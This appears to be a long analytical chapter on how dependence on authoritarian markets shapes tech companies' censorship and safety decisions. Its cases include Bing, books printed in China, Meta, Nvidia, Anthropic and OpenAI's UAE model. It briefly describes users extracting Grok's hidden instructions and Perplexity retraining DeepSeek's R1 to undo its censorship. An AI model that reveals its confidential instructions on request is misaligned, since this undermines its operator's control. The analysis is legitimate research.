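On June 4, 2021, people outside China who searched Microsoft's Bing for images of "tank man" got no results. The phrase refers to the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Gizmodo Australia reported that journalists and security researchers in the United States and Britain ran the search and posted what they found. Google still showed the photograph of the man.

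Microsoft blamed "an accidental human error" for the disappearance of Tank Man images from Bing, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Famed Tiananmen Tank Man photo vanishes from Bing search engine* (2021). The images returned within hours of the first complaints. Microsoft didn't explain in its statement what the error was. Many of Bing's staff worked in China, including some who developed its image-recognition software, so a mistake in a shared system is plausible, but an employee could also have removed the images deliberately.

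In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), Citizen Lab looked for a less obvious kind of censorship in Bing's autosuggestions, the searches it proposes as a user types. The group collected the names of people whose Wikipedia articles had at least 1,000 views in September 2021, which gave 7,186 names in Chinese characters and 97,698 in English letters. During one week that December, the researchers tested the names from Toronto and through a server in Shaoxing, China.

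The researchers ran three searches for each name: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. They counted a name as censored if Microsoft's data showed at least 35 searches for it in that region over six months but none of the suggestions contained it. The threshold excluded names that Bing didn't suggest only because few users had searched for them.

With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met the test. Thirty of them, or 94 percent, were politically sensitive in China. In a random sample of 120 comparable names that Bing did suggest, only 11 were, or 9 percent. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance is about 3 in 100 quintillion. (The 94 percent is the sensitive share of the censored names. Vice reported it the wrong way round, as the share of sensitive names that Bing censored.)

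Among the censored names written in Chinese characters, people searched most often for Zhang Gaoli, the former vice premier whom Peng Shuai had accused a month earlier. Bing therefore did not help Americans following her case find his name.

The result for English letters was less clear at first. Most of the 641 censored names belonged to people connected with pornography. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, including Xi Jinping and the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, and that was too few to rule out chance. Bing might also have handled Chinese names badly in general. The researchers therefore compared the eight censored names written in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, with 120 pinyin names that Bing did suggest. All eight were politically sensitive, compared with 15 percent of the 120, a result that would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

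The test shows a pattern of omissions but not who caused it or why. Citizen Lab considered whether Bing had learned from the searches of Chinese users, who avoid forbidden subjects. That might explain why Liu's name was missing, but not why the president's was, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for him. Deliberate appeasement is also hard to prove, partly because the list of missing names kept changing, which a malfunction in a complicated system could also cause. Microsoft did have a reason to be careful, since the Chinese government suspended Bing's autosuggestions in China for 30 days that December.

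Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a "misconfiguration" affecting a small number of users and couldn't reproduce the other examples. It added that a missing suggestion doesn't mean anyone has blocked it. This is true of a single name, but it doesn't explain the pattern. On May 18, 2022, the day after Microsoft sent Citizen Lab its response, the researchers tested all 366 possible dates. In the American version of Bing, "june fourth" was the only date that produced no suggestions. The Canadian version had no such gap.

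The omissions also spread to other products, because Bing supplies suggestions to the Windows start menu and to DuckDuckGo, an independent search engine that China has blocked since 2014. DuckDuckGo told Vice that it had no assets in China and no relationship with the Chinese government. Its users in Canada still got no suggestions after typing "xi" and a space.

### Books printed in China

Publishers can face the same pressure over books they never intend to sell in China. Pfeffer and Salancik counted supplies as well as sales when they measured dependence, and China supplies much of the world's color printing. Chinese printers must submit books for government approval even when every copy is for export, and because the government can close a printer, it has power over a London publisher that uses one.

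*Chinese Printers Are Censoring Books for Export* (Cader, 2008) reported that two Australian publishers complained about the practice in 2008. Controls tightened in late 2018, when officials began sending every map to Beijing for approval, including maps of places with no connection to China. The Bookseller found that this delayed some books by up to eight weeks. One printer asked to check its customers' sensitive files before submitting them, warning that it could lose its license if it submitted "improper" material three times in a year.

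Some of the changes were small, such as removing the word "Everest" from a New Zealand book about Antarctica because China prefers the mountain's local name. But the Australian publisher Hardie Grant scrapped a children's atlas, with its author's agreement, after objections to a mention of Tibet and to the word "Taiwan" appearing in type as large as "China." Printing it in Germany or Italy would have cost 50 percent more, according to PEN America's *Chinese censorship laws could prompt foreign book publishers to look elsewhere*.

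In 2022 the Financial Times reported that two British publishers, Octopus and Quarto, had altered books meant for Western readers. The Bookseller's *Quarto and Octopus defend changing book content to print in China* summarizes the report. Octopus had removed references to Taiwan from at least two books, in one case a whole section. Quarto had removed mentions of Hong Kong and of the artist Ai Weiwei from separate books, and in another it had changed people's nationality from Taiwanese to East Asian. Octopus said that the changes weren't material, that it asked authors first, and that it printed elsewhere when a forbidden reference mattered to the book. Quarto denied making changes at suppliers' request, but also cited its duty to shareholders and the good value of Chinese printing.

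The Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London made similar edits, which The Guardian reported in April 2026 after obtaining the museum's emails. According to the Museums Association's *V&A censorship claim deeply worrying, says Index on Censorship* (2026), the museum had removed a 1930s illustration of the British Empire's trade routes from the catalog of *The Music Is Black*. The request baffled staff, but printing had already stopped and they thought it was "too late to move print to Europe." The V&A had also dropped a map and a photograph of Lenin from a 2021 catalog on Fabergé. It said these edits were minor and didn't affect the narrative.

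In the earlier formula, the chance of punishment, p, is close to 1 here because the printer won't print the disputed page, and L is the extra cost of printing elsewhere. If printing costs $40,000 in China and 50 percent more in Europe, refusing to remove the map costs the publisher $20,000. On financial grounds, the publisher therefore removes the map if it expects to lose less than $20,000 in sales and reputation by doing so. L rises as the publication date approaches, since moving the job then also delays the book. If the publisher removes the map, readers in every country lose it, because there is only one edition.

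Many publishers still refuse to change their books. Joe Sacco's *The Once and Future Riot*, a work of comics journalism about India, came out about a month late because a Chinese printer objected to its maps, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Politics of Printing Comics in China* (2025). His publisher had it printed unchanged at the same printing company's plant in Vietnam. Fantagraphics, which prints an estimated 30 to 40 percent of its titles in China, moved two books elsewhere in 2024, one of them after censors objected to its Soviet-style architecture. The small publisher Silver Sprocket refused to alter maps in a cookbook and struggled to find another printer that could match the paper and binding. A publisher can keep a book unchanged if it has time and a second printer, which is easier for a large company.

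### How the cases came to light

| Case | How people found out | Time until it was public |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom's closed accounts | Hosts lost access and complained | Days |
| Zoom's slow server (alleged) | American criminal investigation | About five years |
| Bing's "tank man" images | Journalists searched on the anniversary | Hours or days; start unknown |
| Bing's suggestions | Researchers tested about 105,000 names | At least five months; start unknown |
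| Octopus and Quarto books | Newspaper investigation | Up to two years |
| V&A's Fabergé catalog | Request under freedom of information law | More than four years |

People noticed quickly when something they expected was missing. A host who can't log in knows that something is wrong, and anyone who searches for a famous photograph on its anniversary expects to find it. But a slow video call seems like a bad connection, and a catalog without a map seems complete. Outsiders learned about those cases only because prosecutors could demand a company's records, or because the V&A, as a public museum, had to release its emails, which a private publisher would not have to do.

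Spillovers are also easier to discover when there is a second version to compare. Citizen Lab could compare Bing's American suggestions with its Canadian ones, but readers of the Fabergé catalog had no uncut edition. Sony's executives understood that people could compare versions when they cut the Great Wall shot from *Pixels* in every country. The times in the table are probably shorter than is typical because the table omits spillovers that nobody has discovered.

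### One AI model for many countries

A developer can run the same general AI model for users in many countries. If it restricts answers in one country with a separate filter, it can leave the filter off elsewhere. But if it trains the model itself to avoid a subject, the training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, so users in Toronto may get the same evasive answer as users in Shanghai.

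Staff and data can spread one country's rule to users elsewhere even if the developer never decides to apply it there. Citizen Lab suggested that Bing's developers in China might have thought it proper to apply Chinese rules globally, or might have done so without noticing. People who write or grade an AI model's training examples could make the same mistake. If a developer also trains on users' conversations, the caution of people in a censored market could influence answers everywhere. Other companies that build products on the model would pass the restriction on to their own customers, as DuckDuckGo did with Bing's.

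Such a restriction could be harder to find than a missing search suggestion. A chatbot might answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests fluently and accurately but leave out the deaths. If the developer uses the same weights in every country, researchers have no unrestricted version to compare. They must use another company's model, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the restriction.

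Separate versions for different countries make one country's restrictions less likely to reach users elsewhere, but the developer has to train, test and update each version. Suppose a country brings an AI company $50 million in profit a year, and a separate model for it would cost $30 million a year. The company could build that model and keep $20 million, or apply the country's restrictions to everyone and keep $50 million minus whatever it loses to backlash. On financial grounds, it would choose the single version if it expected to lose less than $30 million to backlash, and it would lose nothing to backlash if nobody noticed the restrictions.

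Citizen Lab concluded that no platform can offer free speech to some users while heavily censoring others, and that Microsoft should either end its Chinese censorship or split Bing in two. Its evidence shows that companies often fail to keep censorship meant for one group of users from affecting others, but not that this failure is inevitable. Apple, for example, applied mainland Chinese rules to product engravings ordered by customers in Taiwan. It stopped doing so there after Citizen Lab exposed the practice, but continued in Hong Kong. Citizen Lab also acknowledged that splitting a service could cut users in China off from information abroad.

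A rule for one country can still reach users elsewhere when a company splits its product. The Chinese company ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, yet TikTok told its moderators to censor videos about Tiananmen Square. In 2020 a TikTok executive admitted that the app had censored criticism of the Chinese government, and said it had since dropped those policies. An AI company could train two separate models and still have the same people decide what both may say.

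## When revenue at risk weakens safety work

Most concessions that outsiders have documented concern speech. But a company can also protect its revenue by leaving a fraudster's account open, asking a customer fewer questions or opposing a rule that would block a sale. Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic each had to weigh Chinese revenue against a safety measure, and they made different choices.

### Meta's Chinese advertisers

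China has blocked Facebook since 2009, but it lets Chinese companies advertise there to people in other countries. Facebook's owner, Meta, earned $7.4 billion from these advertisers in 2022 and $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11 percent of its revenue. *Meta allegedly decides to accept high levels of fraudulent Chinese ads* (Horwitz and Tham, 2025) reported from internal documents that about 19 percent of the 2024 money, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The victims included Taiwanese shoppers who bought bogus health supplements and North American investors who lost their savings.

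Their full Reuters articles, which won a Pulitzer Prize, explain how the ads got through. Meta sold most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which earned a commission of about 10 percent. When Meta's automated systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. The agencies also shared their accounts with smaller ones, so Meta often didn't know who was paying for an ad.

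In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. In the second half of the year it cut the share of Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent. Meta had estimated that share across its whole business at 10.1 percent, or about $16 billion. This implies a share of roughly 9 percent outside China, so the team had brought Chinese advertisers to about the same level as advertisers elsewhere.

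The team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. In a February 2025 document, managers gave up the goal of bringing Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm from growing. By mid-2025, the banned share was back up to about 16 percent.

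Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered anyone to disband it. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said Meta had frozen new agencies again in late 2024 because so many of them broke the rules. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes Stone's claim that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50 percent in 15 months.

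Stone's figure could be right, since reports can fall worldwide while Chinese advertisers get worse. But his account doesn't explain why staff kept citing revenue as a reason to hold back. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, most of it under the protection given to partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement staff proposed closing accounts that brought in just $2.8 million a month, and even then they wanted to check first that the colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object.

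Like Sony's emails about *Pixels*, these documents are good evidence because employees wrote them for each other. But they are only the documents that reached Reuters, and Stone said an earlier set gave a selective view.

The sums help explain the decision. At 2024 levels, cutting the banned share by 10 percentage points would remove about $920 million of revenue every six months. In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. (Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit.) The China team's results would have cost almost seven times that amount, though the real loss would have been smaller because other advertisers would have bought some of the space.

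Nobody has shown that the Chinese government asked Meta for anything. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, found that Chinese authorities didn't interfere when the victims were abroad, so the fraudsters ran little risk at home. Meta would have lost this revenue by enforcing its own rules, even without any government retaliation.

This also limits what the case can show about authoritarian markets. Meta restrained its enforcement in other countries too, and it might have treated equally profitable fraudsters in a democracy the same way. Propellerfish found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google required thorough identity checks, so Chinese advertising did not make this much fraud inevitable.

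### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. Its decisions about whom to supply are safety choices, although American export rules limit them. The table's figures come from the company's accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
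|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer is headquartered. If a Singaporean company buys chips and rents them to Chinese developers, Nvidia doesn't count the sale as Chinese revenue. The table may therefore understate how much Nvidia earns from Chinese demand.

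China's share of Nvidia's revenue kept falling. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips to China, about 2 percent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also considering potential sales when he told analysts in August 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there.

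The United States first required licenses for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Huang lobbied for looser rules, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the government relaxed them. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case.

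AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change followed "months of lobbying" by Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia also pledged $25 million to Trump's ballroom project, according to YAC News' *Trump's Nvidia stock trades and China AI chip approvals face congressional investigation* (2026). None of this proves that Nvidia bought the policy, and Trump had also discussed chips with Xi Jinping when they met that October.

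Beijing then held up the sales that Washington had allowed. Nvidia needed permission from both governments, and either could withdraw it. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese officials hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne.

### The rules in late 2026

Nvidia's position changed within a few weeks. Huang resigned in November 2026 after revelations about his personal relationships, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. On November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed data center chips to China, but she didn't explain why.

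A new American rule took effect two days later. It closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use chips they couldn't import, by renting time on them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
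- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's published specifications, about 760 H200 chips would reach that limit.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters.
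- Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The repeal removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models.

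### Are chip controls a safety measure?

Supporters of the controls argue that a government with fewer chips can train fewer advanced models and run fewer copies of them for surveillance, hacking or war. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the military version of this argument at a hearing on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Some supporters add that a longer American lead would give labs time to test their models before release. That benefit depends on the labs using the time for testing, which the controls don't require.

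Huang argues that the controls will backfire because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei, giving it a protected market in which to improve its products. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes his argument that licensed sales preserve American influence. In his written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

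Chinese state media reject the security argument. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) accuse Washington of stretching the meaning of national security to hold back a competitor.

Beijing's behavior in 2026 counts against part of Huang's argument. Chinese companies were short of computing power and Washington was willing to let them buy H200s, but their own government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Licensed sales evidently weren't enough to keep China reliant on Nvidia. Huang could reply that Beijing had come to distrust American suppliers because of the earlier controls, which would fit Hirschman's 1978 argument that the weaker side has a strong reason to escape its dependence. Either way, it remains unclear whether losing chips today slows China's AI developers more than a protected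 market speeds up its chipmakers. Someone who thinks the most dangerous models are a few years away will care more about that slowdown than someone who expects a race lasting decades.

Export controls could slow a Chinese lab's work on dangerous capabilities by making chips scarcer, but they don't make its models any safer, and they could make the American and Chinese governments less willing to cooperate on safety. The 25 percent payment to the US Treasury also weakened the official case for the controls, because it doesn't reduce any threat that an H200 in China poses to American security.

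Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and American labs in general bid against Chinese buyers for scarce computing power, so the labs gain if China gets less of it. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but either argument could still be right.

On November 30 Nvidia changed course. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its advanced chips to verify their users' identities and locations. It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit the types and number of chips companies may export. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang only days earlier, and he was about to face hearings in both chambers.

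Pressure from home seems the best explanation for the timing, as it was for the companies that declined to apologize over Xinjiang. But Nvidia also had much less to lose in China by then, because licensed sales had stopped and Beijing was blocking imports. The new American rule would also have forced some of these checks anyway.

### Anthropic's ownership ban

Anthropic, the American lab that develops the Claude models, doesn't offer them in China. Some Chinese companies used them anyway, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any company under the control of an unsupported country, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also unsupported. The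 ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

The announcement gave no estimate of the cost, but an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei put it at several hundred million in a February 2026 statement about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over limits on the military use of Claude. He had good reason then to stress what the company had given up for national security. Both figures come from the company. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $5 billion when the ban began, so a loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4 percent of it.

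Anthropic's security reasons are serious. It argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can't easily refuse. Anthropic's models could end up helping a hostile military. Chinese companies could also train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation).

Distillation is also a commercial threat. Anthropic warned in its announcement that the banned companies could "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. So the ban seemed likely to protect Anthropic from competitors, and it probably improved the company's standing with security officials in Washington. Amodei had already called for technology sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model, according to Bloomberg Government's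 *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

The ban served both security and Anthropic's competitive interests, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more to the company. A case in which the two conflict would be a better test. Anthropic's objection to authoritarian control also had limits, since it had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as an investor two days before the ban.

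The revenue wasn't secure either. Anthropic's customers in this group were using a service that wasn't officially available in their home country, and several of the largest were developing competing models. Beijing could have told them to stop, or Washington could have banned the sales. If the customers were worth $200 million a year and Anthropic expected to lose 30 percent of the remaining business every year, it would have given up $438 million over three years, not $600 million. But spending on AI was growing very fast, and if these customers had also doubled their spending every year, the total would have been $872 million. The actual loss could therefore have been much smaller or much larger than the first year's figure suggests.

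The ban's effect on security is just as uncertain. A banned company could switch to another developer's model or find an intermediary willing to hide its identity. Ownership is also a crude test, because it excludes a harmless game studio with a Chinese parent as well as a supplier to the Chinese military. Still, Anthropic turned away paying customers when no law required it to. It depended little on them, so the case is weak evidence of what a lab would do if a quarter of its revenue were at risk.

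### The same pressure inside AI labs

Labs make similar decisions about which customers to accept, which accounts to close, how to protect models that run abroad and which incidents to disclose. The evidence that dependence affects decisions about customers and accounts comes mostly from other kinds of companies. For protecting models and disclosing incidents, there is only a plausible explanation of how dependence could weaken a lab's work.

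**Customer screening.** With its ban, Anthropic tightened its customer checks at some cost to itself. Nvidia's experience suggests how such checks can fail. Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also testified that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them.

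Such a defense depends on what the seller knew, and a seller that profits from a customer has a reason not to look too closely. American export law tries to counter this by counting awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Whether Nvidia looked closely enough is still in dispute. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed the rules, and prosecutors haven't publicly charged anyone. No frontier lab is publicly known to have relaxed its screening to keep customers in an authoritarian market.

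Meta provides the best evidence of how revenue at risk affects the handling of abusive accounts. An AI lab could be in the same position if it sold access through local resellers, paid them by volume and let their accounts stay open during reviews. Its safety staff would then have to argue with its sales staff over each large customer. American labs have closed accounts linked to Chinese state bodies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that some of those it closed had sought help with proposals for monitoring social media. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so closing them put little revenue at risk.

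A lab that serves customers from a foreign data center may have to keep a copy of its model's weights there, within the host government's reach. Suppose engineers find a weakness that would let an insider copy the weights, and fixing it requires closing the site for six weeks. If the site brings in $3 billion a year, closing it would cost about $350 million in revenue, and managers may be tempted to keep it running while they look for a cheaper repair. The United States has repealed its export control on model weights, which leaves more of this decision to the labs. There is no public evidence that a lab has accepted weaker security to please a host government or keep its business.

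**Incident disclosure.** A lab that catches a government's hackers using its model has to decide whether to tell the public and whether to name the government. If it has customers or employees in that country, it could warn the victims privately and publish nothing, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. Sheffield Hallam University withheld a finished report under similar pressure, but no such case from an AI lab is public. In November 2025, two months after banning Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic named a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to break into organizations' computers.

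## How AI models are adapted to a market, and what tests show

A company that sells a chatbot in a country with censorship can restrict the chatbot's answers at five points: the text the model learns from, post-training, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, filters on questions or answers, and blocks based on the user's location. Which of these it uses largely determines what users notice and whether the restriction also affects people in other countries.

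### Five places to restrict an answer

When asked how many people died in Beijing on June 4, 1989, an unrestricted AI model will usually give the Chinese government's count of about 200 civilians and outside estimates ranging from several hundred to several thousand.

Whether a model has these figures depends on its training data, the huge collection of text from which it learns to predict words. Censors have removed most accounts of the killings from websites in China. So any developer that gathers Chinese web pages, whether in California or Beijing, gets few of those accounts and a lot of state media, even if no one at the company chose that mix. In 2021 the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained one simple language program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese Wikipedia. The program trained on Baidu Baike placed "democracy" closer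 to words like "chaos" than the other did.

Users can't easily notice this kind of influence, because the answer reads smoothly and doesn't show that anything is missing. It can affect anyone, anywhere, who asks in Chinese. But large models learn from many languages, so one trained on English text about the death toll can often give it in Chinese.

In post-training, a developer can teach a model to withhold figures it has already learned. Graders reward the answers the company wants until the model gives them reliably. The model may then refuse outright, which users notice, or give a few sentences about "political turbulence" in 1989, which users may not recognize as an omission. Because the restriction is in the weights, it applies wherever the company uses the same version of the model.

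Anyone who has a model's weights can try to undo its censorship with more post-training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 of these subjects.

Most chatbots also receive standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the company writes and users don't normally see. One sentence telling the model to follow official Chinese accounts of 1989 could be enough to remove the outside estimates from its answers. A company can change these instructions within minutes and write different ones for each country, so this kind of restriction reaches users elsewhere only if the company uses the same text everywhere.

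Users sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions. In February 2025, some users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

A filter is a separate program that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Some filters are crude enough for users to notice. In early 2025, people using DeepSeek's app watched answers about Chinese politics begin to appear and then vanish, replaced by an apology. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 politically sensitive topics in Chinese to R1 through DeepSeek's API, the interface that lets other software use a model. For some topics, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk." People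 who download the weights and run the model on their own computers avoid the filter, so filtering spreads less easily than post-training does.

OpenAI and Anthropic block users in mainland China by location, so a person in Shanghai gets no answer to this question or any other. That person knows that the service is missing. A user in Toronto loses nothing as long as the company can tell the two users apart, which Zoom couldn't do in 2020.

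Chinese regulators target several of these points at once. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must sample each source of training text and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. To test the model, they draw at least 300 questions at random from the bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

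The same standard requires a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system. Developers again test a random sample of at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A developer therefore has to teach its model acceptable answers to some political questions, because a model that refused them all would fail. Users are less likely to notice a slanted answer than a refusal.

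### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 6, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the AI company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI officials said the country's government would use it. People familiar with the project said OpenAI was tuning the model to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

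That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to. The details were not yet settled at the time. But the customer had unusual influence. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. Companies connected to him were also investing in OpenAI and building a data center with it.

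OpenAI planned to adapt its existing model by post-training because training a new one would cost too much. Albergotti gives the example of tuning a model to make better use of the dialect samples already in its training data. The same technique can change how a model answers political questions. An outsider who hears only that OpenAI has fine-tuned a model for the Emirates can't tell whether the model now handles Gulf Arabic better, describes the ruling families more favorably, or both.

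The ordinary version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to restrict answers when Emirati law prohibits the content, and to tell users that it had done so. For example, someone who asked about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them might get a message that the request violates local law.

Most localization is much less contentious than this. OpenAI is also piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the national curriculum, and few people would object to that. Emirati officials can also reasonably ask for a tool that writes good Arabic and reflects their procedures. The dispute is over how far a customer may change what the model says about public affairs, and OpenAI published rules on that the same day.

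### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out two groups of commitments, both from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. The "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including those for governments. The others apply only when OpenAI offers a product directly to consumers.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Versions run by other organizations |
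|---|---|---|
| No use for severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No use for manipulation, exclusion or eroding civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Protection of individuals' privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| Localization doesn't change the substance or balance of facts | Binding | Encouraged |
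| Each response shows what the law made OpenAI omit, and why | Binding | Encouraged |

The right-hand column is based on the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles in it. This looser standard would most naturally apply to a version built for Emirati officials to use at work. If so, OpenAI could supply a model that leaves out criticism of the monarchy, without any notice, and still keep its consumer promises.

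OpenAI's justification is that users can always use the consumer version for a transparent experience. That helps an official who wants a second opinion and has ChatGPT on a phone. It helps less when a resident writes to a ministry and an official drafts the reply with the government's model, because the resident may not know that a model was involved.

OpenAI made a related promise in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It said it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But it also said that developers can explicitly steer a model's point of view within safety boundaries. A government using the model as a developer could therefore instruct it to present the official position. OpenAI added that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which has other layers such as monitoring and policy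 enforcement.

The red lines would still apply, and the ban on manipulation is the most relevant. A tool that helps a ministry's press officers openly promote the government's line isn't obviously manipulative, since promoting that line is already their job. A chatbot that presented the same line to schoolchildren or voters as neutral fact would be easier to call manipulative. OpenAI's published principles don't specify where between these two cases a political slant becomes manipulation, so much depends on who uses the model and what they know about it.

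The consumer promises also have a gap, because OpenAI's Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its rule that localization may not override the main principles. A 2021 Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that mocks the state or damages its reputation, and a cautious lawyer could read that as covering a large share of political criticism. OpenAI's February policy partly compensates by promising to flag each omission and say what type of information was removed and why. Google made a similar promise in 2006, when it told Chinese users that it had removed search results. Such notices let users look elsewhere but don't give them the missing facts.

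OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the most recent update, on August 18, 2026, changed guidance on teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and how a model should describe its own abilities, and made a few smaller edits. The notes list no change to the red lines or to localization, so both sets of commitments appear to stand.

### What OpenAI has released in the UAE since

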